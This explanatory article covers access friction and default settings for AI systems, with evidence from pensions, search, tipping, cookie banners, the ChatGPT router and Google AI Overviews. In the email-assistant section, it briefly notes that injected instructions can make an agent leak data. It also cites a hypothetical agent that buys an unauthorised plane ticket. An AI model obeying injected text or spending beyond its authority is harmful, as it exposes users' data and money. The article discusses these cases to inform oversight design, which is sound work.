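# Access Friction and Default Settings in the Deployment of Powerful AI Systems

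## What are access friction and default settings in an AI system?

Access friction is the time, effort, money or proof of identity that a person needs before using a system or feature. A default is the setting that applies to a person who makes no choice. Together they influence how many people use an AI system, how carefully they use it and whether anyone checks what it does. Some developers give their most capable models only to users whose identity or purpose they have checked. Other companies turn AI features on by default, and a few give users no way to turn them off. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of interface designs that push people towards AI, gives the example of the AI comments that the fitness app Strava added to its users' activities.

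### Basic terms

A library creates access friction when it requires proof of address before issuing a card. The ringtone on a new phone is a default because it plays until the owner picks another. The meta-analysis *When and why defaults influence decisions* found across 58 studies that people are more likely to end up with an option when it is preselected.

Workplace pensions illustrate the difference between opt-in, opt-out and active choice. In *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Carroll, Choi and colleagues compare three ways for an American employer to enrol new staff in a savings plan. In an opt-in plan, a new employee stays out until she signs up. In an opt-out plan, the employer enrols her and she stays in until she asks to leave. Under active choice there is no default, and she must say yes or no before a deadline.

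Active choice is harder to arrange than it sounds, because some people will not answer. At the large financial firm that Carroll and colleagues studied, new hires had 30 days to return a form with their preference. About 5% never did, and the firm treated them as having declined, so there was still a default, though the firm did not publicise it. A designer can avoid a default only by stopping people from going any further until they answer, for example with a compulsory screen during phone setup. It is also not active choice when a designer sets no default but never asks people to choose. Most website owners who can refuse to let AI companies train on their pages never make the decision if it is left to them, according to *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026).

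Invocation is the act of starting a system on a particular occasion. A washing machine starts when someone presses the button or a timer runs out. With software, the trigger may be a person, a schedule or another program.

### Four separate decisions

An argument about whether an AI feature should be "on" can run together four decisions, each with its own default and its own friction.

| Decision | Question | Possible defaults | Typical friction |
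|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Can this person get the system at all? | Included with every account, or only on request | Payment, a waiting list, proof of identity |
| Enablement | Is it on for this person? | On or off for a new user | Finding the setting and changing it |
| Invocation | What sets it to work on an occasion? | A click, or an event such as a new email | The click, or the effort of dismissing unwanted output |
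| Authorisation | Does each action need approval? | The system waits for a yes, or acts and reports afterwards | Reading and answering each request |

The Firefox browser's menus distinguish between AI features that are available and those that are enabled. According to Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls*, "Available" means that the user can see and use a feature, "Enabled" means that the user has opted in, and "Blocked" means that the feature is hidden and cannot be used. A single switch blocks all current AI features and makes blocking the default for future ones.

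Most public argument about opt-in and opt-out is about enablement. When Apple introduced Apple Intelligence, its suite of generative AI features, in October 2024, users had to turn it on themselves, TechSpot reported. By January 2025 Apple had decided to turn it on by default for everyone with a capable device. A columnist in The Star's *Apple made a major change to Apple Intelligence* (2025) thought this premature for a product still in beta. Iowa Public Radio's *Opt in or opt out?* (2026) returned to the dispute in July 2026, using the example of an Instagram image generator that Meta had by then paused.

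Several parties may influence one enablement setting. Google offers customers of its office software "smart features", which include letting its Gemini model summarise documents and draft text. These features are off by default for organisations based in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland or the UK, and on by default everywhere else. An administrator can set a different default for the staff or set none, and each employee can override it. Overriding it takes some effort. According to Google's instructions for Gmail on a computer, the user has to open the settings, open the full list of settings, scroll down the "General" tab, open another menu, change the setting and save.

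Invocation as a design choice predates current products. In the late 1990s, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* described LookOut, a Microsoft Research assistant that read email and helped schedule meetings. In manual mode, it acted only when the user clicked its icon. In automated mode, it estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something each time they opened a message. Based on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

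The system decided whether to act or wait by comparing expected utilities. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an action, *b* what she gains if the system takes an action she wants, and *c* what she loses if it takes one she does not want, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is the better choice when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *c*, which means when *p* exceeds *c* / (*b* + *c*). If *b* and *c* are equal, the system should act when *p* is above 50%. If *c* is nine times *b*, it should act only when *p* is above 90%. Horvitz expected the system to guess wrong sometimes, so he wanted users to have a quick way to start or stop the service by hand.

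Authorisation matters most for agents, AI systems that take actions, such as running commands or filling in forms, rather than only answer questions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, sets out four levels of human involvement. At the tightest level, a person approves every step. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, the agent needs approval only for critical steps or failures, such as deleting a database or paying more than a set amount. At the loosest, the agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

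### An office email assistant, one default at a time

In a hypothetical example, an accounting firm pays for an email assistant for all its staff, and the IT department turns it on in every mailbox. The assistant drafts a reply to each incoming message without waiting for a request, but it must ask before it sends anything. Dana, an employee, gets sixty messages a day that need an answer. She finds a draft reply to each one, reads the drafts as carefully as her patience allows, corrects some and approves the rest.

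**Availability.** Suppose a firm makes staff apply for an AI assistant, with a reason and a manager's signature. Only those who want it enough to fill in the form will use it. The firm then has a record of who has the assistant and why, which makes problems easier to trace. But it loses sight of any employee who gives up on the form and pastes a client's letter into a free chatbot on a personal phone. Mozilla notes a similar but smaller gap in Firefox, where blocking the browser's AI features does not stop extensions from using outside AI services.

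**Enablement.** Now the firm pays for everyone again, but the assistant stays off until an employee turns it on. Only employees who look in the settings end up using it, and some who would have liked it never find it. Oversight, meaning people's ability to notice what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it, improves in one respect, because everyone who sees drafts has asked for them and knows that a machine wrote them. Nothing else changes for employees who opt in, and they still face sixty drafts a day.

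**Invocation.** The assistant could again be on in every mailbox but draft only when Dana clicks a button. The same people would have access to it, but the number of drafts would fall from sixty to perhaps fifteen, one for each click. Dana would also read the client's message before deciding whether she wants help, whereas an automatic draft is there before she has formed a view.

The button also changes who can trigger the assistant. With automatic drafting, anyone who knows Dana's address can trigger it by emailing her. IMDA warns that attackers can use injected instructions, text planted for the model to obey, to make an agent leak data it can access. Requiring a click keeps most strangers' messages away from the model, though it does not remove that danger.

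**Authorisation.** In the final case, the assistant again drafts replies automatically, and it now sends them without asking. Use is as high as it can go, and sixty replies go out under Dana's name even on a day when she is ill. Checking happens only after the replies are sent, if at all. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper, recommend giving users a ledger of an agent's actions, as a lighter measure than approval. They add that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval. A wrong tax figure is hard to reverse once it reaches a client's inbox. The firm could choose a middle setting, such as requiring approval only for messages that go outside the company.

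The four settings also interact. Shavit and colleagues point out that a user who must approve many decisions has to make each one quickly, with less thought. Dana gives each permission prompt (a request for approval before a single action) less attention when she gets sixty than she would if she got fifteen. Automatic drafting therefore weakens the approval rule without changing it.

Authorisation also has a default, which is what happens when Dana does not answer. A draft may wait in the outbox until she approves it, or it may go out after ten minutes unless she objects. A vendor could advertise that either product asks before sending, but only the first would hold the draft while she was at lunch.

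### Why the stakes rise with capability

If a search page shows a chatbot's answers to everyone by default, more people read them, including the wrong ones, but a person still has to decide whether to act on them. An agent takes actions itself, so its default settings affect what it does in people's names.

IMDA separates an agent's autonomy from its "action-space", the range of actions it can take. An agent may be able to only read a database or also change it, and it may work inside a sealed test environment, on the organisation's own systems or on outside services. Each extension of this range increases the harm that a forgotten setting can do. In a hypothetical case from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The purchase would have been prevented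 if the company that deployed the agent had required explicit approval, if the user had withheld the power to spend money, or if the airline had required a human's consent.

LookOut's calculation also applies to the cheesecake agent. When LookOut opened an unwanted calendar, *c* was the click needed to close it. For the agent, *c* is the fare. Better models guess people's wishes more accurately, which raises *p* and is a reason for less friction. But giving models wider powers raises *c*, because each wrong guess does more harm, and that is a reason for more friction. A default that suited a drafting tool may therefore be a bad one for the same model once it can send, pay or delete, even if the model makes fewer mistakes than before.

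AI products that can do more on their own also tend to come with more settings. *Delegation and Oversight* (Caro-Burnett, 2026) scored 35 AI product configurations on how much autonomous action they allow and how rich their interfaces are, including permission settings, activity logs and approval controls. The correlation was 0.55 overall and 0.90 among the 14 commercial general-purpose configurations. Caro-Burnett chose the examples to show variety and scored them with ChatGPT's help, so the figures are a rough guide. A product can also have one feature without the other. A hospital could give staff a claims-review system with logs, templates and permissions but still require a human to approve every claim, while a customer-service agent could edit records by itself but offer users few tools to supervise it.

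Caro-Burnett's economic model also shows how much power the provider has. The provider sets a ceiling on autonomy, and the user decides how much work to delegate within it. Because the user's expected gain in the model grows in proportion to the share she delegates, she delegates either nothing or everything the ceiling permits. Real users are surely less all-or-nothing, but many will use a product roughly as it comes, so the provider's ceiling and defaults will do much to determine how much they delegate.

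### Two concerns that pull against each other

Low friction lets more people benefit from an AI system. An employee who would never have filled in a form to request access can get help with her letters, and people can have tasks they already know how to do done faster and more cheaply. Low friction also leads more people to use the system uncritically. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* (2026) applies this point to the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. It argues that if the interface never makes the overseer pause, the overseer will approve the system's outputs without examining them and take the blame for its failures.

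High friction gives people time to check, but its advocates concede that it has drawbacks. *Cognitive Agency Surrender* favours deliberate friction but warns that high friction everywhere would worsen decision fatigue, especially for people with cognitive decline or little digital experience. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that compulsory choices can force people into a slow decision at a bad moment, when they may not be qualified to make it. IMDA considers continuous human oversight of all agent workflows impractical at scale. Some people respond to a barrier as Dana did to the application form, by giving up or finding an unsupervised substitute.

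Some friction burdens people who are trying to opt out, without prompting anyone to check the AI's work. *Imposing AI* found that many AI features are extremely easy to trigger but take effort to refuse, and that on Google Play turning one off is not a permanent decision. The accounting firm could instead give every employee the assistant without a form, but require a click before each draft and a yes before each email goes out, so that the effort comes when Dana has something to check.

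## Why do people keep the settings they are given?

Suppose an accounting firm turns on an email assistant in every mailbox, and an employee named Dana leaves it on. She may like it. She may dislike it but find the settings menu too tedious, or she may not have realized she could turn it off. She may assume that the IT department had good reasons for turning it on, or she may never have used another assistant and so can't judge whether it would suit her better. The firm's usage figures would look the same in every case, but a simpler menu, a reminder or a free trial of another assistant would each help in only some of them.

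### Four causes

**Switching cost** is the effort or expense of changing a setting, for someone who has thought of changing it. The effort includes the mental work of deciding. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a savings account linked to their salary. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as a 50% matching contribution would have. After further experiments, they attributed the effect largely to the mental work of comparing savings plans and to present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate effort or expense. Someone with present bias can put off a two-minute change for years, always intending to make it the next day.

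**Inattention** means that a person never considers changing a setting, even if they would prefer a different one. Shortening the settings menu doesn't help inattentive users, because they never open it.

**Reading the default as advice** is a third cause. The classic evidence is *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001), which compared employees hired before and after a company began automatically enrolling new staff in its 401(k), the American workplace retirement account. Participation among new hires more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many of the new participants also kept the employer's default contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier hires had chosen. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees taking the default as investment advice. It was often poor advice, because people who kept the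 default rate missed part of the employer's matching contribution.

Knowing about a default does not seem to reduce its influence. *Ethically Deployed Defaults* reports seven experiments in which disclosing the default changed consumers' judgments of its fairness but did not weaken its effect. The default led people to focus on reasons for choosing it, and they did not know how to correct for that. Asking them to state their preferred option weakened the effect.

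The fourth cause is **lack of experience** with the alternative. A person who has used only one product has to guess what the other is like, and a default gives her no occasion to try it.

### What inattention can do by itself

Suppose a share *i* of people never think about a setting, and a share *p* of the rest want the feature. Under opt-in, the feature is on only for attentive people who want it, a share of (1 − *i*)*p* of everyone. Under opt-out, it is also on for the inattentive, so the share rises by *i* to (1 − *i*)*p* + *i*.

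In a group of 1,000 people with *i* = 34% and *p* = 40%, 660 people are attentive and 264 of them want the feature, so 264 have it on under opt-in. Under opt-out, the 340 inattentive people also have it on, which brings the total to 604. The difference would still be 340 if *p* were 10% or 90%. A company that gains 340 users by moving a feature from opt-in to opt-out has learned how many customers ignore their settings, not whether they like the feature. If the inattentive people have the same tastes as everyone else, 204 of those 340 would rather have it off.

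When changing a setting takes effort, some people who have thought about it still keep the default because they do not care enough to switch. Suppose this describes one attentive person in ten, or 66 people. Half would mildly like the feature, and the other half would mildly prefer to be without it. All 66 keep the default they are given, so 33 go without a feature they would like under opt-in, and 33 keep one they would rather not have under opt-out. The gap in use between the two defaults therefore widens by 66, to 406.

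Advice and experience work by changing *p*. If a feature is on by default, some attentive people may come to want it because they trust whoever turned it on or because they have tried it. If this raises *p* from 40% to 50% under opt-out only, the gap is again 406.

| What is at work | On under opt-in | On under opt-out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention only | 264 | 604 | 340 |
| Inattention and a switching cost | 231 | 637 | 406 |
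| Inattention and a default that changes what people want | 264 | 670 | 406 |

Someone who sees only a gap of 406 cannot tell which of the last two rows produced it. A shorter menu would narrow the gap in one case and have no effect in the other. Researchers have to remove the causes one at a time to separate them.

### Separating the causes in web search

Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, did this with Google and Bing. In spring 2024 they recruited 2,354 US desktop computer users through Prolific, an online survey panel. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded which search engine they used. The analysis covers the 1,461 who met all the criteria and kept the extension for two months. At the start, 96% of participants used Google for most of their searches.

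Survey participants in one group had to choose a default search engine and were then guided through setting it. This removed most of the effort and any chance of overlooking the question. Only 1.2% of Google users switched to Bing, while 14% of the much smaller number of Bing users switched to Google. Effort and inattention had therefore kept very few Google users from switching to Bing, given what they thought of it at the time, but had kept some people on Bing who preferred Google.

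The researchers offered a second group $10 to make Bing their default for two days, and 81% of the Google users accepted. Nobody reminded them to change back. Among those who accepted, Bing's share was 66% after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. In a survey of those still using Bing, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they wanted to keep it.

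A third group was paid to use Bing for two weeks and then had to choose again without payment. Of the Google users who had switched for $10, 33% chose to stay with Bing, compared with the 1.2% who chose it without having tried it. Among those who stayed and answered a survey, 66% said Bing was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The second answer suggests that habit explains part of what looks like learning about quality.

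Allcott and colleagues estimated the size of each cause by comparing the groups, using a model with more elaborate versions of the formulas above. If effort kept people on Google, the active-choice group should have left it in greater numbers than a control group whose settings were unchanged. The two groups hardly differed, so the estimated switching cost is negligible, at 0.4 cents per two weeks of use. The estimate of inattention comes mainly from comparing people who were not prompted to change back with people who had to choose again. It implies that 34% of users are persistently inattentive (95% confidence interval: 20% to 41%). The rest have an 82% chance of considering the choice in any two-week period, so most of those who want to change back do so within a month.

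The estimate of switching costs warrants some caution. So few Google users wanted to leave that we can learn little from them about how much effort would stop someone who did. The 42% who stayed on Bing without preferring it include both people who blamed the effort of switching and people who forgot. Participants were also younger and better educated than American adults overall, and they probably did not sign up on computers that an employer manages. Allcott and colleagues note that this could lead them to underestimate switching costs for defaults set by an institution, as Dana's was.

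Phones are also missing, and switching may be harder on them. *Competition by Design*, by Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, describes a follow-up study with fifteen conditions, nine of them on iPhones. In some of these, a small program changes the default automatically or asks the user to pick from a list, whereas participants in Allcott and colleagues' study had to change the setting by hand.

Another test in the search experiment suggests that people can notice a product has become worse and still not switch. The researchers offered a group of Google users $10 to use Bing for two weeks and, for half of them, secretly reversed the order of the results on each Bing page. These participants rated Bing lower than the others did. But when they later had to choose a search engine, Bing's share was only 3.4 percentage points lower among them. That difference could be due to chance, though the data are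 also consistent with a fall of up to 9 points.

Allcott and colleagues then simulated several policies for the American desktop market, where Google's share starts at 89%. If Chrome asked new users to choose a search engine at installation, Google's share would fall by 1.3 percentage points, because most people would pick the engine they already know. If every browser came with Bing as its default, Google's share would fall by 39 points. That would cost the average user the equivalent of $73 a year, because many inattentive people would be stuck with an engine they strongly dislike.

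A delayed choice screen did better than either. Bing would be the default for the first two weeks, and then the browser would make the user choose. Google's share would fall by 15 points, and the average user would be about as well off as before. The two weeks would give people the experience with Bing that they lack, and the compulsory choice would include those who would never have opened the settings. The result assumes that two weeks are enough to learn what Bing is like and that everyone makes a considered choice when the screen appears. Allcott and colleagues concede that it would be hard to implement.

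### When a small effort is enough

Effort seems to matter far more when people tip in New York taxis. *Defaults and Decisions*, by Kwabena Donkor, analyses 8.6 million tips. The payment screen offered buttons for 20%, 25% and 30%, and passengers had to enter any other tip themselves. Donkor distinguishes an "opt-out cost", the effort of working out and entering another tip, from a "deviation cost", the discomfort of leaving less than one thinks right. He attributes 84% of adherence to the default tips to the two acting together.

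Neither the effort of entering a tip nor the discomfort of leaving too little would have much effect alone. If entering a tip took no effort, passengers would enter the amount they had in mind. If leaving too little caused no discomfort, they could enter zero and save the whole tip, which would usually be worth the effort. Together, the two make pressing a button an easy way to avoid feeling mean. A passenger who thinks 17% is right for a $13.75 fare would tip $2.34, and the 20% button costs 41 cents more. Estimates in the online appendix to Donkor (2026) imply an average opt-out cost of about 70 cents, so many passengers in this position will press the button. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2021), describing an earlier version of the paper, put the cost at around 90 cents.

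The taxi data also bear on whether people read defaults as advice. In 2010, one payment company's tip buttons started at 15% and another's started at 20%. On fares of $15 or more, 33% of passengers entered their own tip when the buttons started at 15%, and 43% did when they started at 20%. Among passengers who entered their own tip, 3.6% gave almost exactly 15% with the lower buttons, compared with 12% with the higher ones. The higher buttons had evidently not persuaded that 12% that 20% was the right amount.

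Although the data cover millions of trips, the split between the two costs depends on a survey of only 402 people. Donkor used their guesses about what others would consider an appropriate tip to estimate what people would tip without any buttons. When Donkor instead used people's own views of an appropriate tip, the estimated strength of the deviation cost was 58 times as large and the model fitted the data less well. The claim that both costs matter is therefore better supported than the exact figure of 84%.

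Donkor's conclusion that effort matters and Allcott and colleagues' estimate that it is negligible mostly describe different situations. A taxi passenger has to use the screen to pay, so she can hardly overlook it, while a browser never requires its user to think about search engines. Changing a search engine also takes only a minute and lasts for years, whereas a passenger who enters her own tip saves perhaps 40 cents and must repeat the effort on the next ride. A small effort can therefore affect whether she enters her own tip, even if it is too small to affect whether people change their search engine.

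Some disagreement remains because the models classify behaviour differently. Donkor's model has no separate term for inattention, so a passenger who presses the first button without thinking counts as someone with a high opt-out cost. Allcott and colleagues might have called the same person inattentive.

Dana faces both kinds of default. The assistant's on/off setting is like the browser setting, which she could change once if she thought of it. Choosing whether to send its draft or write her own reply is like the tip, and she has to do it sixty times a day.

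People also face the same small decision repeatedly with cookie banners, which ask website visitors for permission to track them. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) reports a field experiment with 563 Chrome users in the United States. A browser extension showed them one of six banner designs, chosen at random for each website, and passed their answers to the site where it could. Participants first visited 20 assigned websites and then browsed as usual for a week.

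When all the options were visible, users accepted all cookies in 65% of their answers on the assigned websites and rejected them in 24%. Moving "reject all" behind an extra click, which took users about four seconds, cut rejections by 17.8 percentage points, to about a quarter of their former level. During ordinary browsing, the same change cut rejections by 9.4 points, from 14%. Changing the colour or order of the options shifted acceptance by no more than 4 points.

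When Farronato and colleagues put "accept all", the option most people wanted, behind an extra click, acceptance during ordinary browsing fell by 43 points, but rejections rose by only 9. Most of the others closed the cookie banner without answering. Friction placed in front of a popular option may therefore lead people to make no choice, and the outcome then depends on the default.

Many participants did not know what that default was. In the final survey, 52.2% believed that closing the banner meant rejecting cookies, and 21.7% believed it meant accepting them, which is how American websites normally treat it. The four causes above all assume that people know what will happen if they do nothing, but about half of these participants were wrong about it.

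Repeated decisions also take time. Farronato and colleagues found that the average interaction with a plain banner took 7.3 seconds during ordinary browsing, and participants visited about 53 websites a week. In the October 2025 version of their paper, they estimate that a single choice in the browser, applied to every site, would leave users $4.60 a week better off than they are under current American practice. That is more than seven times the gain from removing manipulative designs alone. The advantage may be smaller, since a summary of their May 2026 revision puts the gain from a browser-level choice at 2.5 times the gain from banning those designs.

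### How far to trust the published effects

In the meta-analysis of 58 studies mentioned earlier (Jachimowicz et al., 2019), defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, roughly the difference between half of people choosing an option and three quarters choosing it. The results varied a good deal, and in two studies the default made people less likely to choose the option. Effects were larger in consumer decisions than in environmental ones. They were also larger where people saw the default as the status quo or as a recommendation, which fits the idea that some people read defaults as advice.

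Averages of this kind may be too high because of publication bias, the tendency of journals and researchers to publish striking results and leave disappointing ones unpublished. In 2022, researchers disagreed over how much this bias had inflated the average effect of nudges, a broad group of interventions that includes defaults, reminders and changes of wording. Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 publications and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data with a correction for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04, close to zero. They added that effects differed so much between studies that some nudges could work even if the average one does not.

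The corrected average combines defaults with leaflets and reminder letters, so it is little help in estimating the effect of defaults alone. Publication bias is also less of a concern for the search and cookie experiments, because both teams registered their plans before collecting data, and for the taxi study, which used administrative records of millions of trips. Still, publication bias is a good reason to treat 0.68 as an upper estimate and to expect a new default to have a smaller effect than the best-known examples.

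The pension result has also shrunk, but for another reason. Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, tracked employees' savings in nine 401(k) plans over the longer run. Many employees leave their employer, often before they are entitled to keep all of its matching contributions, and a large percentage of the money comes out of the accounts when they go. Many also refuse automatic escalation, a default that raises their contribution rate over time. After accounting for this, automatic enrolment raises long-run saving by 0.6% of income. The earlier estimate was 2.2%, according to InvestmentNews' *401(k) auto features don't help savings as much as thought, researchers find*. The Center for Retirement Research's *Savings Boost from Auto-Enrollment Wanes Over Time* reports that the estimated gain at firms that introduced enrolment and escalation together fell from 3.5%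 of income to 0.8%.

*The Edlin factor strikes again* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a reader who describes automatic enrolment as the crown jewel of the nudge literature and says about three quarters of its effect is now gone. Madrian and Shea's finding that the default changed who joined the plan still stands, but the default had far less effect on how much people ended up saving.

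The gap in participation between opt-in and opt-out also narrows over time. NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* charts participation among employees who had to sign up for themselves, which rose from about 25% in their first month to 80% by the twentieth. In the simple model, *i* is a fixed share of people who never attend to the choice. A more accurate model for pensions would let *i* fall month by month, so that the gap is widest at the start.

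The effect of a default depends on what has to happen after the choice. *Defaults are not a panacea* illustrates this with organ donation. Consent rates were 3 to 25 times as high in countries that presume consent as in countries that ask people to register, but donation rates were only 1.16 to 1.56 times as high. Similarly, an email assistant that is on in every mailbox saves no time for employees who delete its drafts unread.

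## How much do defaults raise the use of AI?

Suppose an accounting firm turns on an email assistant in all 200 of its mailboxes. It could report 200 users the next day. But 150 employees see a draft in the first week, 80 send one or ask for another, 50 are still doing so six months later, and 30 get through their mail faster than they would have without the assistant. The firm could report any of these numbers, from 30 to 200, as its number of users.

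**Exposure** means that a system's output reached a person, whether or not she wanted it. **Deliberate use** means that she chose to use the system or act on its output. **Continued use** means that she still does so after the novelty wears off, and **benefit** means that she is better off than she would have been without it. A default directly affects exposure, but its effect on the other three depends on what people do next. Companies' user counts rarely separate the four. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that 1 billion people use ChatGPT every week, but a weekly count treats someone who asked one question the same as someone who works in ChatGPT all day.

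### The ChatGPT router

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, which tends to make them better at hard questions but slower and more expensive to run. Until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model generally had to pick it themselves, and few did. According to the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, over 99% of free users had never used one. GPT-5 came with a router, software that decides which AI model answers a given request. According to Fortune (2025), the router automatically switched to deeper reasoning when needed.

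Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the share of free users using reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7%. Among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, it had risen from 7% to 24%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. The share grew by a larger multiple among free users but by more percentage points among subscribers (17, compared with at least 6), so which group appears more responsive depends on the measure used.

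SemiAnalysis reported a similar jump but described users as "exposed" to reasoning models, which is the more accurate word. The 7% included people who typed a question as usual and happened to get an answer from a reasoning model, even if they never knew which model had replied.

Other things besides the router also changed in August. Willison (2025) noted that consumer accounts lost the older models as soon as they received GPT-5. Old chats with o3, a reasoning model, reopened in GPT-5's reasoning version, while chats with GPT-4o and several others reopened in standard GPT-5. After complaints, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users within days. It also let people choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Partially Rolls Back GPT-5, Restores GPT-4o for Subscribers*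 reported that paying users also got much higher limits, up to 3,000 reasoning requests a week.

Some of the rise among Plus subscribers may therefore come from people who already liked reasoning models and could now use them more freely. The higher limits cannot explain the rise among free users, so that rise is better evidence of the default's effect. But it still comes from comparing use before and after the change, in a week when people were coming to try a heavily publicised new model.

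On 11 December 2025, OpenAI withdrew the router from free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest paid plan. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) explain that these users would get GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice". Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

The Decoder, drawing on a WIRED report, gives other reasons. A source familiar with the matter said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. Sending more questions to expensive models also cost OpenAI money. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat, judging by their feedback, and that the router might return once the technology improved. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributed the change mainly to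 money.

The claim about daily use rests on one unnamed source, but it is consistent with other evidence. Platformer reported that ChatGPT's usage had plateaued since the summer, and that an October memo had set staff a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI continued to favour speed. In January 2026 it cut the standard thinking time of its reasoning model for people who had chosen that model, because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. In April it introduced "Fast answers", which replies to common questions more quickly and stays on unless the user turns it off.

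If the source is right, a default that raised exposure to better answers also lowered continued use. People were not necessarily worse off. Some probably gave up waiting, but others may have got a full answer and had no reason to return the next day, and both would reduce the daily count. The Decoder argues that people have learned to expect faster answers to be better, and that OpenAI should have taught them otherwise.

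The withdrawal could have been a second test of the default if OpenAI had not released GPT-5.2 on the same day. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor The Decoder's report gives the most informative number, the share of free users who chose "Thinking" by hand afterward. A fall back to under 1% would suggest that people had learned nothing from four months of automatic reasoning about whether they wanted it. The Google users who kept Bing after their paid trial knew which search engine they had been using, but many ChatGPT users did not know that there were different models to choose from, so they had little chance of working out why an answer was better.

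The router had also sent conversations that showed signs of psychological distress to models designed to handle them. Free users lost this function too, but OpenAI says the change was justified because GPT-5.2 Instant scores better on safety benchmarks.

Reasoning has stayed opt-in for free users since then, but with less friction. In August 2026 OpenAI replaced the menu item with a "Think" button. Its picture of the button shows a dialog headed "Get smarter answers" that lets the user turn on deeper reasoning or upgrade to a paid plan. For subscribers, automatic switching moved in March 2026 from the main list of models to a "Configure" menu, though it stayed on for anyone whose last chat had used it. By the end of October, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, Plus and Pro subscribers set the amount of thinking themselves with a slider. ChatGPT Business, the version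 for companies, kept a setting that adds thinking automatically. The models behind these controls change every few months, and *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026) reported another changeover in late November.

### AI summaries in Google Search

Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by its AI, on many search results pages without being asked. Their effect is easier to measure than the router's because researchers have removed them for some people and not others.

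Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited American desktop users through Prolific. All of them used Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. Of the 3,710 people who started the screening survey, 1,065 qualified and installed a browser extension, fewer than the 1,500 or so that the researchers had planned for when they registered the study. The extension assigned each person at random to one of three groups for two weeks in early 2026:

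- 396 people saw Google as usual, with summaries wherever Google chose to show them.
- For 374 people, the extension removed each summary and moved the links up to fill the gap.
- For 295 people, every search went to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

The marketing news site PPC Land reports the results from the June 2026 revision. Google produced a summary for about 41% of searches (42% in the April draft). On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on 0.37 outside links on average, and people for whom the extension hid it clicked on 0.62. Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8%. The share of searches that ended without a click on an outside link rose from 54% to 73%. Where Google produced no summary, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

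Averaged over all searches, including the majority that have no summary, the effect is smaller. In the April draft, people with normal Google clicked on 0.52 outside links per search and people without summaries clicked on 0.64, a reduction of about 19%. A single website can lose much less. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, used Google's introduction of summaries at different times in different places to compare visits from search engines to English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French. They estimate that the summaries cut English Wikipedia's search traffic by about 5%. Unlike random assignment, their method cannot rule out that the drop came from something else that changed for English articles over the same period.

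Nobody in the experiment opted in to summaries, but many people evidently relied on them. When the extension hid the summaries, participants who had said beforehand that they were comfortable using AI tools clicked on 0.28 more links per search. The less comfortable half of the sample clicked on 0.15 more, a smaller but clear increase. Many of these less comfortable participants would probably not have opted in to summaries.

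A summary's position on the page also seems to matter. Hiding summaries that would have appeared at the very top raised clicks by 88%, while hiding those lower down had no measurable effect. However, Google decides where each summary goes, and it may put them lower on searches where people would have clicked anyway.

Whether people benefited is less clear. After the two weeks, the groups with and without summaries gave the same ratings for satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. More than 95% of people in both groups had noticed no change to their search page or were unsure if it had changed. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors away from publishers without measurably improving users' experience.

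The summaries may have given people equally good answers with fewer clicks. Saving a few seconds forty times in two weeks would be a real gain, even if it were too small to change a five-point rating. But such a gain should appear first in the survey question about ease. Google has also argued that the summaries remove idle clicks, so the remaining clicks are of higher quality. The revised paper tests this by measuring how often people went straight back to the results, how often they left a site within ten seconds, and how long they stayed. None of these differed between the groups. The experiment did not test whether people ended up with correct answers, and the results of such a test could favour either side.

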